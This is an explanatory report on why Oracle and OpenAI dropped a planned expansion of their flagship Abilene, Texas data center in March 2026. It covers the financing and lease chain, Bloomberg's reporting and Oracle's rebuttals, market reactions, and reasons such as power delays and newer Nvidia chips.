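# The dropped Oracle and OpenAI data center expansion in Abilene, Texas (March 2026)

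## What was the planned expansion at Abilene, and who were the parties?

The Abilene expansion was a proposal to enlarge a data center campus in Abilene, West Texas, where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, would have leased the additional buildings, and OpenAI would have paid to use the computers inside. The companies announced the idea in September 2025 but never signed a lease. They dropped it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), and some commentators took the news as the first sign that the AI spending boom was weakening. Oracle and OpenAI kept the existing campus, where construction continued.

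The industry measures large data centers by electrical power, usually in gigawatts (GW), because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), or about the output of one nuclear reactor. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, compared the demand of a 1 GW facility to that of nearly a million homes. Goldman also said that, until recently, even the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) had no data centers above a few hundred megawatts. Spending on buildings, chips and power equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex, because the owner will use them for years. AI capex is the part spent on AI.

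The developer at Abilene is Crusoe, which builds the data center and leases it out. Oracle is the tenant, meaning it leases the building and fills it with servers. OpenAI is Oracle's customer.

Abilene is also the flagship of Stargate. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, alongside President Trump, as a plan to invest up to $500 billion in 10 GW of American data centers. The name later took on other meanings. In July 2025, *OpenAI, Oracle Add 4.5 GW to Stargate AI Data Center Buildout* (Bowden, 2025) described Stargate as a company formed that January, with Oracle among its first equity partners. On the same day, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) used the name for the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its dealings with Oracle, SoftBank and the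 chip-rental firm CoreWeave.

The second description is more useful for understanding who finances Abilene. Stargate has no financial part in the site, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*, which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. Individual companies hold the debts and leases, and some of them started work before Stargate was named. Crusoe, for example, broke ground in June 2024.

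### The chain of contracts

Lancium, an energy technology company, owns the land. When the project became public in July 2024, Crusoe (2024) said that Lancium would supply the site and its grid connection, and that Crusoe would own and develop the data center. Crusoe's law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), negotiated the ground lease, under which Lancium keeps the land and Crusoe builds on it. Lancium also builds the substations. In March 2025 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), which recruits industry to the city, listed a new 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation under construction. Together they make 1.2 GW, the figure usually quoted for the campus.

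The buildings belong to a joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Crusoe is also the developer, which designs, builds and operates the site. It started in 2018 as a cryptocurrency miner running on waste natural gas, and in May 2025 its leaders were still saying that they had never built anything close to this scale, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Blue Owl, a New York asset manager with $273 billion under management at the time, invested through its real estate funds. Primary, a new firm of data center veterans, had a comparatively small stake and contributed mainly by making introductions. Its co-founder John Sheputis told Bisnow that "Primary essentially put the deal together."

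Oracle leases the whole campus from the joint venture. Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes it as "100% long-term leased" in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). The length of the lease is less clear. The Financial Times reported a 15-year lease in May 2025, according to the trade magazine DBTA, and a 17-year lease that November, in the source for The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). The later article gives no reason for the change.

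Oracle has to equip the buildings. It planned to spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for Abilene, according to Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. DBTA reports a quantity of around 400,000 GB200s, which are part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The chips, which Oracle owns, therefore cost well over twice as much as the campus that houses them.

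OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle to run its models and owns neither the buildings nor the hardware. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to reporters at Abilene in September 2025 about spreading out such costs, while discussing a new deal with Nvidia. In Goldman's account, Altman said that chips make up so much of the capital spending that OpenAI would find it hard to pay for them up front, when its revenue arrives over many months, and would rather "pay as we go".

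### Who borrows, and who loses if the next party leaves

The campus costs about $15 billion to build, and the joint venture raised the money in two rounds. The partners announced the first in October 2024, a $3.4 billion venture for two buildings and 206 MW. It included a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). The second round, in May 2025, raised $11.6 billion for the other six buildings, including $7.1 billion in debt from JPMorgan, Bisnow reported. The two loans total $9.4 billion, while the Financial Times put the debt at $9.6 billion, plus around $5 billion in cash from the owners. By either count, lenders provided almost two-thirds of the cost. The $15 billion excludes Oracle's chips, which Oracle has to fund itself, partly through corporate borrowing.

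JPMorgan lent the money to a special purpose vehicle, a company that Crusoe and Blue Owl set up only to hold this project. Oracle's rent repays the loan. According to The Irish Times, if Oracle stopped paying, JPMorgan would take over the land and the data center but could not pursue Blue Owl or Crusoe for any shortfall. Lancium owns the land, so "land" here presumably means the ground lease. Crusoe and Blue Owl would lose the cash they had put in, and JPMorgan would own eight highly specialized buildings and need to find tenants for them.

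If OpenAI withdrew, Oracle would still owe rent to the joint venture and would still have the chips, for which it would have to find other customers. Even an orderly end to OpenAI's contract could leave Oracle exposed, because Oracle's leases last much longer than its customer contracts. Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted that Oracle expected to book roughly 75% of its $523 billion backlog of customer contracts within 60 months. With a lease of 15 or 17 years, that leaves about a decade of rent with no customer yet signed. Oracle's annual report warned investors about the risk of paying for excess space and the large fees for leaving such leases early. Alex Haissl, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, concluded that Oracle "is effectively being paid for taking on lease-duration risk".

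As of November 2025, OpenAI had borrowed very little and had not drawn on its $4 billion credit line from several banks, while its partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion in connection with its business. This was deliberate, and one of OpenAI's senior executives told the Financial Times that the question was, "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?"

Lancium took out a $350 million term loan and a $250 million standby letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if Lancium does not) in October 2025 to support the first 1.2 GW, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026). Lancium looks fairly well protected if companies further along the chain run into trouble, because a bank that took over the buildings would have good reason to keep paying for the land under them. Nvidia has even less at stake at this site once Oracle has paid for the chips.

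In describing its general strategy, Blue Owl has told investors that it takes on no construction, power delivery or operating risk in its data centers because it uses triple-net leases, in which the tenant pays the taxes, insurance and upkeep. If the same holds at Abilene, delays and cost overruns fall first on Crusoe as the builder, and on Oracle to the extent that it needs the space by a certain date.

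Oracle had no lease at the proposed expansion, so it owed no rent there, and its withdrawal could not put a loan like JPMorgan's into default. The withdrawal left Crusoe with a site to develop and no tenant. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft took over the project before the end of March.

### The campus in March 2026

Crusoe started the first two buildings in June 2024 and the other six in March 2025. The finished campus will have 32 data halls in about 4 million square feet, with 300 MW of on-site generation in addition to the grid connection. Each building is designed to hold up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200s (Crusoe, 2025), so the eight together could hold the 400,000 in Oracle's reported order. More than 6,400 construction workers were on the site every day in September 2025, according to an Oracle fact sheet (2025). Oracle also says there that gas turbines will eventually serve as backup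 power, and that the closed cooling loop needs only about 12,600 gallons of water per building per year.

Oracle delivered the first racks of Nvidia hardware in June 2025, and OpenAI began using them soon afterwards. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that two of the eight buildings were running by early March 2026 (*Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan*, The Manila Times, 2026). Those two are the smaller ones, at about 100 MW each, and together they account for about a sixth of the planned power.

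Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, gave a higher estimate of four operational buildings with 0.6 GW of capacity, and illustrated the site with a satellite image from 24 March. The gap may be due partly to timing and partly to definitions, since Oracle counted buildings in full operation, while Epoch AI infers capacity largely from the cooling equipment visible from above. In May 2025, Crusoe expected the second phase to come online in mid-2026, but by late March 2026 it expected completion by the end of the year (Crusoe, 2026).

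### Three commitments that the news ran together

Much of the coverage in March 2026 reduced the story to the word "canceled", with little care about what the companies had canceled, as Tom's Hardware complained in *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle and OpenAI had three separate plans that are easy to confuse.

| | First Abilene campus | 4.5 GW agreement | Abilene expansion |
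|---|---|---|---|
| Public since | July 2024 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Size | 1.2 GW | up to 4.5 GW | 600 MW, later about 800 MW |
| Place | Abilene | several US sites | next to the first campus |
| Position in early March 2026 | leased to Oracle, partly running | in force | no lease, talks over |

The 4.5 GW agreement is by far the largest. Oracle agreed to develop that much capacity for OpenAI in the United States, and the companies later valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. OpenAI described the capacity as "additional" to the Abilene campus and said the two together would bring Stargate to "over 5 gigawatts". The Reuters source said in March 2026 that the 4.5 GW agreement was still on track.

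OpenAI (2025) first mentioned the expansion publicly on 23 September 2025, when it announced five new Stargate sites. Three of the sites were with Oracle, in Shackelford County, Texas, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and in the Midwest, at a location that turned out to be in Wisconsin. The announcement listed Abilene separately from the five, as an "additional potential expansion of 600 megawatts near the flagship Stargate site". SoftBank (2025) published the same text under the names of all three companies, so all three had described the expansion as potential and none had promised to build it.

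The announcement said the 600 MW expansion and the three new Oracle sites could together deliver "over 5.5 gigawatts". Read literally, that total excludes the first campus, but Oracle's fact sheet from the same day gives the same total with the first campus included.

Oracle's version, in which the 5.5 GW includes the first Abilene campus, is probably right. The announcement put all of Stargate at "nearly 7 gigawatts", including SoftBank's two sites (1.5 GW), the first Abilene campus and some CoreWeave projects. If the 5.5 GW excluded the first campus, the total would pass 8 GW even without CoreWeave. Oracle's version also fits the July agreement, since the first campus's 1.2 GW and the agreement's 4.5 GW add up to 5.7 GW, which is close to 5.5 GW. On this reading, the expansion was one possible site for part of Oracle's 4.5 GW, not an addition to it. None of the companies said this in September,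 but it would explain why the Reuters source could say in March both that the 4.5 GW plan was intact and that another campus would now supply the expansion's share.

### 600 or 800 megawatts?

The announcement put the expansion at 600 MW. Bloomberg's March story described the site growing from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, which implies an expansion of about 800 MW. PFI stated the 800 MW figure explicitly in its summary. Tom's Hardware used both 600 MW and 2 GW in one article.

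One figure may measure critical IT load, the power that reaches the computers, and the other total site power, which also covers cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI puts the usual ratio of total power to IT load at around 1.3, so 600 MW of computers would need about 780 MW in all. Crusoe's campus for Microsoft next door will have two buildings with 336 MW of critical IT load each, or 672 MW together, and a 900 MW power plant. At that ratio, 600 MW of computers would correspond to a plant of about 800 MW.

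This explanation has problems, although the figures seem to fit. The 1.2 GW of the first campus is a total: Crusoe called it "total power capacity" in the release that ran as insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). Epoch AI estimates the computers' share at 824 MW, a ratio of nearly 1.5, which would turn 600 MW into more than 870 MW. The explanation also requires the companies to have mixed the two measures when they added up their 5.5 GW. Goldman, reporting on the event, wrote that the expansion would "draw" 600 MW, which sounds like total power. The companies may still have mixed the measures, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* warns that power capacities are reported inconsistently across the Stargate sites. The plan may also have grown between September and March, and no source establishes which explanation is right.

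## What did Bloomberg report, and did the companies deny it?

On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had "scrapped" plans to expand the Abilene campus. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Two days later, Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". Some outlets took this for a denial, but Oracle did not state in either of its two posts on the subject that it still intended to lease the expansion.

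Bloomberg's Brody Ford, Ed Ludlow and Dina Bass wrote, in the text that Insurance Journal reprinted, that the companies had decided against "tentative plans to lease a large expansion". The lease was "never-finalized", according to Tom's Hardware, so neither company broke a signed contract by dropping the plans. Some commentary used the word "unravel", which suggests that an agreement fell apart, but Bloomberg's reporters did not use it.

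### The claims and their sources

Most of the story's new information came from people Bloomberg did not name because the talks were private. The table lists the main claims with the companies' public replies up to 10 March.

| Claim | Basis in the story | Public reply |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and OpenAI dropped the plan to lease the expansion | unnamed people | OpenAI confirmed it; Oracle did not address it |
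| The companies had been discussing growth from 1.2 GW to about 2.0 GW since mid-2025 | no source given | OpenAI confirmed only that it had considered expanding |
| Financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts complicated the talks | unnamed people | none |
| Meta was considering the site, with Nvidia's help | unnamed people | Meta and OpenAI declined to comment; Nvidia did not respond |
| Reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe | unnamed people for an outage; no source given for the strain | both companies said the relationship was strong |
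| The 4.5 GW agreement remained on track | no source given | Oracle said it had completed the leasing |

The central claim, that the two companies had dropped the expansion, is also the best supported. That Friday, Reuters published *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (Babu and Singh). Most of the article repeats Bloomberg, but Reuters also had its own source, who said that another campus would supply the 600 MW. On Monday, CNBC's sources said that OpenAI was no longer interested in the expansion. Microsoft eventually acquired the site, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), so there is no real doubt that Oracle and OpenAI had given it up.

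Bloomberg's account of why the talks failed is weaker because it relies on unnamed people and no company commented on it. Those sources said the negotiations dragged on and then "fell apart", which suggests the companies failed to agree, while OpenAI described the outcome as its own choice. Both can be true, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting it that way.

On Oracle's relations with Crusoe, Bloomberg reported that winter weather had disrupted some of the liquid cooling machinery earlier in the year and put buildings out of service for days. Oracle replied, "We are very proud of our relationship and our progress in bringing capacity online." Crusoe said that the two companies were "operating in lockstep". Neither quoted statement contradicts the account of the outage. The statements are also weak evidence of how well the companies were getting along, because Oracle has a long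 lease on buildings that Crusoe operates, and both would have reason to call the relationship strong even during a quarrel.

The expansion may have been canceled six months before Bloomberg's report. Industrial Info Resources, a firm that tracks construction projects, had listed two further Abilene buildings as canceled in its database since September 2025. In *Flagship Stargate Data Center Campus Expansion in Texas is Questioned*, written for the firm, Funderburk (2026) thought these might be the expansion Bloomberg meant. If so, the companies had lost interest in the extra space long before the Iran war or the trouble in private credit, and investors could learn little about either from the March news.

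The dates make this hard to accept. Oracle and OpenAI announced the potential expansion in late September 2025, the same month the database recorded a cancellation, and the Reuters source in March was clearly referring to the 600 MW in that announcement. The two buildings may not even match the expansion, since The Decoder described Oracle as trying to interest OpenAI in six more. The database may have recorded an earlier version of the plan.

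### How share prices moved

The story came out while American markets were open. Oracle's shares had been well up on the day but lost all of that gain, according to Kawa's *Oracle drops after report that it and OpenAI scrapped plans*. They closed down 1.2% at $152.96.

This was a small move for Oracle. The shares still finished the week 5.2% above their starting price of $145.40, according to figures in Briefly's *Oracle Leads Data Center Stocks as Applied Digital and CoreWeave Sink*. The brokerage Oppenheimer had upgraded the stock that week. The shares had also fallen by more than half since their peak of $328.33 the previous September, so the price already reflected a good deal of worry about Oracle's spending.

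Shares in some companies with no part in the Abilene talks fell much further. Suresh (2026), in *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans; Meta Eyes Site*, gives the day's losses as 2% for CoreWeave, over 10% for the data center developer Applied Digital, and over 15% for Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centers. Nvidia and AMD both hit their lows for the session. Nvidia fell even though Bloomberg had just reported that it was working to keep its own chips in the expanded site and AMD's out. Kawa suggested that investors saw any weakness among the biggest AI spenders as bad for every supplier.

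One data center does not account for all of these losses. Bleeker (2026) noted in *Oracle Leads Data Center Stocks as Applied Digital and CoreWeave Sink* that CoreWeave and Applied Digital had both had a bad week, partly because of investors' reactions to their latest results.

SoftBank's shares fell the most among the Stargate partners. They lost 9.8% in Tokyo on Monday, 9 March, the first trading day there after the story, about twice as much as the Japanese market as a whole. ForkLog's *Investors Disillusioned with SoftBank's Bold Bet on OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, attributed SoftBank's loss to the dropped expansion.

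The Abilene news can explain only part of SoftBank's fall. Oil prices were surging, and Bleeker expected that alone to cause a major sell-off on Monday. If the Japanese market fell half as far as SoftBank did, the wider decline accounts for roughly half of SoftBank's loss. Investors had also been turning against SoftBank's bet on OpenAI for months, and the shares had lost nearly half their value since the autumn. SoftBank was neither an owner nor a tenant at Abilene, so the news could hurt it mainly by casting doubt on OpenAI.

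### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg before publication. Afterwards Sachin Katti, an OpenAI infrastructure executive, wrote on X that Abilene was one of the largest AI data center campuses in the United States, and that OpenAI had considered expanding it further but chose to put the additional capacity elsewhere. According to The Decoder, Katti also wrote that OpenAI was developing more than half a dozen sites across several states.

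This was the only on-the-record statement from either company about the expansion itself, and it confirmed Bloomberg's main claim. It also matched the Reuters source's account that OpenAI was moving the capacity rather than giving it up. The same day, Katti pointed to the start of work at another Stargate campus, in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Funderburk reported that Katti later reposted Oracle's rebuttal, which would be strange if OpenAI had taken it to mean the expansion was still on.

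### Oracle's replies

Sources disagree about whether Oracle first replied on 8 or 9 March. Tom's Hardware dates the post to early Monday the 9th, and Funderburk dates it to late Sunday evening. Sunday is correct for the United States. Each X post's ID number encodes the time of posting, and Serenity Monitor, a site that translates market posts into Chinese, has kept a post that quotes Oracle's statement. That post's ID gives a time of 11:57 p.m. on Sunday, 8 March, in New York, so Oracle had posted by then. It was already Monday morning in London, and in Tokyo it was the middle of the trading day on which SoftBank's shares fell.

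Oracle's post began, "Recent media activity about the Abilene site are false and incorrect." Oracle said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep" (the phrase Crusoe had already given Bloomberg), with two buildings fully operational and the rest of the campus on track. It also said it had completed leasing for the additional 4.5 GW it had agreed to provide to OpenAI.

Neither point conflicts with Bloomberg's story, which described the existing campus as partly running and still under construction, and the 4.5 GW agreement as on track. Oracle came closest to addressing the expansion in a last sentence quoted in Capacity's *Oracle denies it's abandoned Texas AI data centre expansion* (2026): "We continuously evaluate sites around the world to meet the growing demand." A company could write that even after evaluating a site and turning it down.

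This was easy to miss. Oracle had issued a denial and the news was about the expansion, so Capacity's headline mistakenly said that Oracle had denied abandoning the expansion. Malik (2026) made the same mistake the next day in *Oracle Says Flagship Data Center Expansion On Track*.

Ludlow replied on X shortly after Oracle's post. Ludlow wrote that Oracle and OpenAI had given up on leasing the expansion, but that their 4.5 GW agreement was still on track and they had announced more projects under it, including one near Detroit. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) called this reply a "correction", but both statements were already in the original story.

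Oracle's post complained of "recent media activity" without naming Bloomberg, and Ludlow acknowledged that it also followed other reports over the weekend. Some of the coverage was wrong. Suresh placed the whole 4.5 GW agreement at Abilene, and Bleeker summarized the news as Oracle failing to finish the last stages of its Abilene project. Either account could lead readers to think the campus itself was in trouble, and Oracle was entitled to say otherwise. But it could have cleared up the confusion with one sentence about the expansion, as Katti had.

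Early on Tuesday, 10 March, Oracle posted again, complaining that recent reports showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of how AI data centers are built and operated." It said its data centers could take several generations of hardware from a range of vendors, probably in response to CNBC's report the day before that OpenAI wanted newer Nvidia chips at other sites. Oracle added that Abilene was on schedule with 200 MW running, and that "any claim that the planned capacity at this site is delayed is inaccurate."

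Oracle's statement about "planned" capacity at Abilene didn't contradict Bloomberg's report, because the planned capacity was the original 1.2 GW once Oracle had dropped the expansion. Oracle's shares rose 2% before the market opened, which Malik attributed to relief that the expansion was going ahead.

Oracle also had reason to want to calm investors that week, because it was due to publish quarterly results after the market closed on Tuesday. Shareholders had also sued it over its disclosures about the data center program. Tom's Hardware thought the lawsuit helped explain why Oracle disputed the report so forcefully when it could have ignored it.

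### Was Oracle right about the rest?

Later evidence supports the 200 MW figure. Epoch AI had at one point counted four buildings as running, but in April another Oracle post implied that the total was still only 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the group went back to counting two and moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November.

Oracle's claim that the campus was "on schedule" is harder to defend. By late March, Crusoe's completion date had slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete" on 23 November 2026, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed the site at its full 824 MW of computing power on 1 November. By either account, the campus was finished or nearly finished several months after Crusoe's earlier date. Oracle may have been working to a later schedule agreed with OpenAI, in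 which case its statement was accurate by that schedule. Bloomberg had not reported that the existing campus was late, so Oracle was denying a claim that Bloomberg had not made, though it turned out to be partly true.

The statement that Oracle had completed leasing for the 4.5 GW went further than Bloomberg's "on track" and was the only real news in the rebuttal. However, a lease does not guarantee electricity. According to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026), Oracle formally notified a developer in September 2026 of energy delays at a site in New Mexico. A force majeure notice invokes events outside a company's control that interfere with a contract.

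### The fake insider

By 9 March, a screenshot was circulating of an apparent LinkedIn post in which "Michael Su", supposedly an insider at OpenAI or Crusoe, seemed to confirm the original report. Ed Zitron, a technology writer, called it "more than likely fake" on Bluesky, citing a deepfake scanner's result, a profile address that read "michaelsermon", and the lack of any verifiable record that such a person had worked at the companies listed. Tom's Hardware later described the post as a confirmed fake, and the profile disappeared from LinkedIn.

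The scanner result is weak evidence because such tools make mistakes, but the missing work history is harder to explain. The forgery has no bearing on whether Bloomberg was right. Katti, an insider, had confirmed the main claim under his own name three days earlier.

### Earlier denials

Oracle had disputed unwelcome news about its OpenAI business before. In early February 2026, after doubts arose about a separate deal between Nvidia and OpenAI, Oracle posted that the deal had "zero impact" on its own financial relationship with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle's shares, which had been up about 2%, promptly turned to a loss of about 2%. Investors seem to have taken the reassurance as a sign of trouble.

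In a closer parallel, Bloomberg reported on 12 December 2025, again citing unnamed people, that Oracle had delayed the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle's shares fell as much as 6% that day, and shares of Nvidia, CoreWeave and the chip designer Broadcom also fell.

That time Oracle answered the claim directly. Its spokesperson Michael Egbert said, "There have been no delays to any sites required to meet our contractual commitments", according to Ashraf (2025), in *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*. Egbert also said that Oracle and OpenAI had agreed on the delivery dates after signing their contract. The investment bank RBC Capital told clients it had confirmed that there was no delay, but it had only asked Oracle's management, so its confirmation adds little to Oracle's own word.

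The denial does not rule out that Bloomberg was partly right. It covers only sites that Oracle needed to meet its contract, and changing a date by mutual agreement is not a breach. Later filings with the state of Texas give completion dates of April and May 2028 for the ninth and tenth buildings at the Shackelford County campus, one of the sites Oracle is developing for OpenAI. Epoch AI (2026) assumes that each building will be fully operational six months after its filed completion date. The filed dates are consistent with Bloomberg's report, but they would be equally consistent with Oracle's denial if the two buildings were never due in 2027.

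## Why did Oracle and OpenAI drop the expansion?

OpenAI dropped out first, probably by mid-February 2026, and chose to put the capacity at other sites. Oracle tried to keep the expansion for a different customer, then gave up too. Reporters offered five reasons: the financing terms, OpenAI's changing forecasts, a wait of about a year for electricity, the arrival of newer Nvidia chips, and a cooling failure at the existing campus. Some of these reasons may have mattered to only one of the two companies, so the reports conflict less than they seem to.

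### Two separate withdrawals

Bloomberg described a single decision by both companies. On Monday, 9 March, the technology news site The Information reported two separate decisions in a newsletter by Anissa Gardizy, *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion in Abilene*. Gardizy wrote that OpenAI had declined the extra space "several weeks ago". Oracle still planned to expand the site for another AI customer, according to someone involved in the talks, but decided against it "last weekend".

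Oracle probably made its decision on the weekend of 28 February to 1 March. The Information posted the newsletter on Monday, 9 March, which would suggest the weekend of 7–8 March. But Bloomberg had already reported on Friday the 6th that Oracle was out and Meta was considering the space, and Nvidia had paid Crusoe a deposit by then. The later date is still possible, since Crusoe could have looked for other tenants while Oracle was deciding, but then Bloomberg would have reported Oracle's withdrawal a day before it happened.

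If Gardizy's account is right, OpenAI made its decision before the Iran war. The war began on 28 February, only nine days before the newsletter, and nine days is too short to be "several weeks".

It is less clear whether the war influenced Oracle. The company probably withdrew during the war's first two days, while American stock markets were closed. To have acted because of the war, it would have had to rethink many months of negotiation almost overnight, so the timing is probably a coincidence. If Oracle instead withdrew on 7–8 March, it had a week of war and surging oil prices to consider. Bloomberg did not mention the war as a factor.

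| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI begin discussing growth from 1.2 GW to about 2.0 GW |
| 23 September 2025 | The companies announce a "potential" 600 MW expansion |
| 2 November 2025 | Land clearing begins for two more buildings, according to Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | Winter weather puts buildings at the existing campus out of service for days |
| By mid-February 2026 | OpenAI declines the expansion (inferred from The Information) |
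| 20 February | Bloomberg reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $600 billion by 2030 |
| 27 February | OpenAI announces a $110 billion funding round |
| 28 February | The Iran war begins |
| 28 February – 1 March | Oracle gives up the expansion (the likelier reading of "last weekend") |
| 6 March | Bloomberg reports that the companies have dropped the plan |
| 9 March | CNBC and The Information publish their accounts of OpenAI's reasons |
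| 27 March | Crusoe announces a campus for Microsoft on the site |

### OpenAI's changing plans

Bloomberg's sources partly blamed OpenAI's "often-changing demand forecasting", according to Insurance Journal's reprint of the article. Bloomberg did not report whether the forecasts were rising or falling, and OpenAI's known plans showed signs of both.

OpenAI aimed to secure commitments from SoftBank and Oracle for 10 GW over three years by the end of 2025 but fell short, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which drew on The Information. OpenAI relied on cloud companies instead of building its own data centers. The shortfall would seem to give it a strong reason to take another 600 MW.

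In February, however, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. It had previously spoken of commitments worth more than $1.4 trillion. That earlier figure covered "the coming years" and had no stated end date, so the gap between the two figures overstates the cut, if there was one.

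Even $600 billion is a lot for OpenAI. Its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and it forecast more than $280 billion for 2030. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate between those figures, it would total roughly $630 billion from 2026 through 2030. The infrastructure plan would use nearly all of that, leaving little for salaries and other expenses. Oracle's 4.5 GW agreement, at more than $300 billion over five years, would take half of the $600 billion.

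Dropping the expansion probably saved OpenAI little or nothing. The companies' September figures suggest that the expansion was one possible site for part of the 4.5 GW, which OpenAI would have to pay Oracle for wherever Oracle built it. If the expansion was instead in addition to the 4.5 GW, OpenAI had a good reason to decline, because 600 MW at the same price per gigawatt would cost it about $8 billion a year.

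A cash shortage is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision. On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon would pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion, nearly a third of the round, only once certain conditions were met, according to Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (2026). OpenAI had probably turned down the expansion before the announcement, but by 20 February it was already close to a deal for more than $100 billion.

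In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would use 5 GW of Nvidia's upcoming Vera Rubin systems, with 3 GW for inference (running finished models) and 2 GW for training. OpenAI had ended 2025 with about 1.9 GW of computing capacity in total, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. In September 2025, however, OpenAI and Nvidia had signed a letter of intent for at least 10 GW, at least twice as much. The Decoder reported that the original deal would not go ahead as announced.

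OpenAI's plans had shrunk from its boldest announcements but were still several times larger than anything it was running. It could be selective about sites, but it still needed many of them. Gardizy wrote that, in short, the Abilene news did not mean demand for AI computing was cooling.

### Power and newer chips

CNBC's sources gave a more specific reason on 9 March. According to Malik's summary, they said the added capacity would take about a year to come online, and by then OpenAI hoped to have Nvidia's next generation of chips in larger clusters elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reported that Gardizy gave much the same "real reason", that the site would have no power for roughly a year, by which time Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would be available. The two reports appeared on the same day and may share a source, so they may not be independent.

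The evidence supports the claim about power. The first eight buildings need the 1.2 GW that the campus's two substations provide, so the expansion required a new supply. Crusoe now expects to energize the first of Microsoft's two buildings there by mid-2027, about 15 months after the March reports, according to Particle.news' *Crusoe to Build 900 MW AI Campus in Abilene for Microsoft*. Epoch AI uses completion dates from regulatory filings and expects the buildings to be operational in September and November 2027. Microsoft's project has its own power plant, and Oracle's version might have followed a different schedule, but these dates suggest that "about a year" was, if anything, optimistic.

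The argument about chips is based on Nvidia releasing new ones faster than companies can build data centers. A new generation or major upgrade comes out about once a year. Blackwell was current in early 2026, Vera Rubin was due in the second half of the year, and Tom's Hardware expected an upgraded Rubin in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and Epoch AI's dates imply 22 to 24 months for the two buildings of the expansion. A company that commits to the newest chips when construction starts may therefore open its building with chips one or two generations old.

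That could be an expensive mistake, because Tom's Hardware says Vera Rubin has five times Blackwell's inference performance and costs about a tenth as much per token (a short piece of text). It gives no test results for either figure, so both are best treated as claims about ideal conditions.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest a smaller gain. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. It estimates that the first campus, which uses Blackwell chips, holds 1.02 million H100 equivalents on 824 MW. It expects the expansion, filled with Rubin chips, to hold 1.48 million on 672 MW. By these estimates, the newer chips would provide about 1.8 times as much computing power per megawatt, at a little over half the capital cost per unit.

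The 1.8 and fivefold figures probably differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI counts raw arithmetic operations, while the fivefold figure is for inference and may be per chip. Performance per megawatt is the more useful measure at a site limited by power.

Waiting can be worthwhile even at the lower figure. Suppose one hall opens with Blackwell, and another with the same power supply opens a year later with Vera Rubin. If Rubin is five times as productive, the second hall matches the first's total output three months after opening. If Rubin is 1.8 times as productive, it takes about 15 months, still short compared with a 15-year lease. But OpenAI did not face this choice at Abilene, because nobody could have opened a Blackwell hall there before the power arrived.

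Another objection to the argument is that an unbuilt hall can take newer chips. At the first campus, Oracle's first racks arrived a year after construction began. Tom's Hardware argued that OpenAI would have been "paying for hardware that is a generation behind", but cited no plan to put Blackwell in the new buildings. Epoch AI expects those buildings to hold Rubin chips now that Microsoft has the site. Nvidia also worked to find a new tenant who would fill the site with its products, which suggests that it saw no problem with putting newer chips there.

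Oracle made much the same point in its 10 March post about supporting several generations of hardware. It had an interest in reassuring customers and investors that its buildings would not become obsolete, but the claim is hard to dispute for those still being planned.

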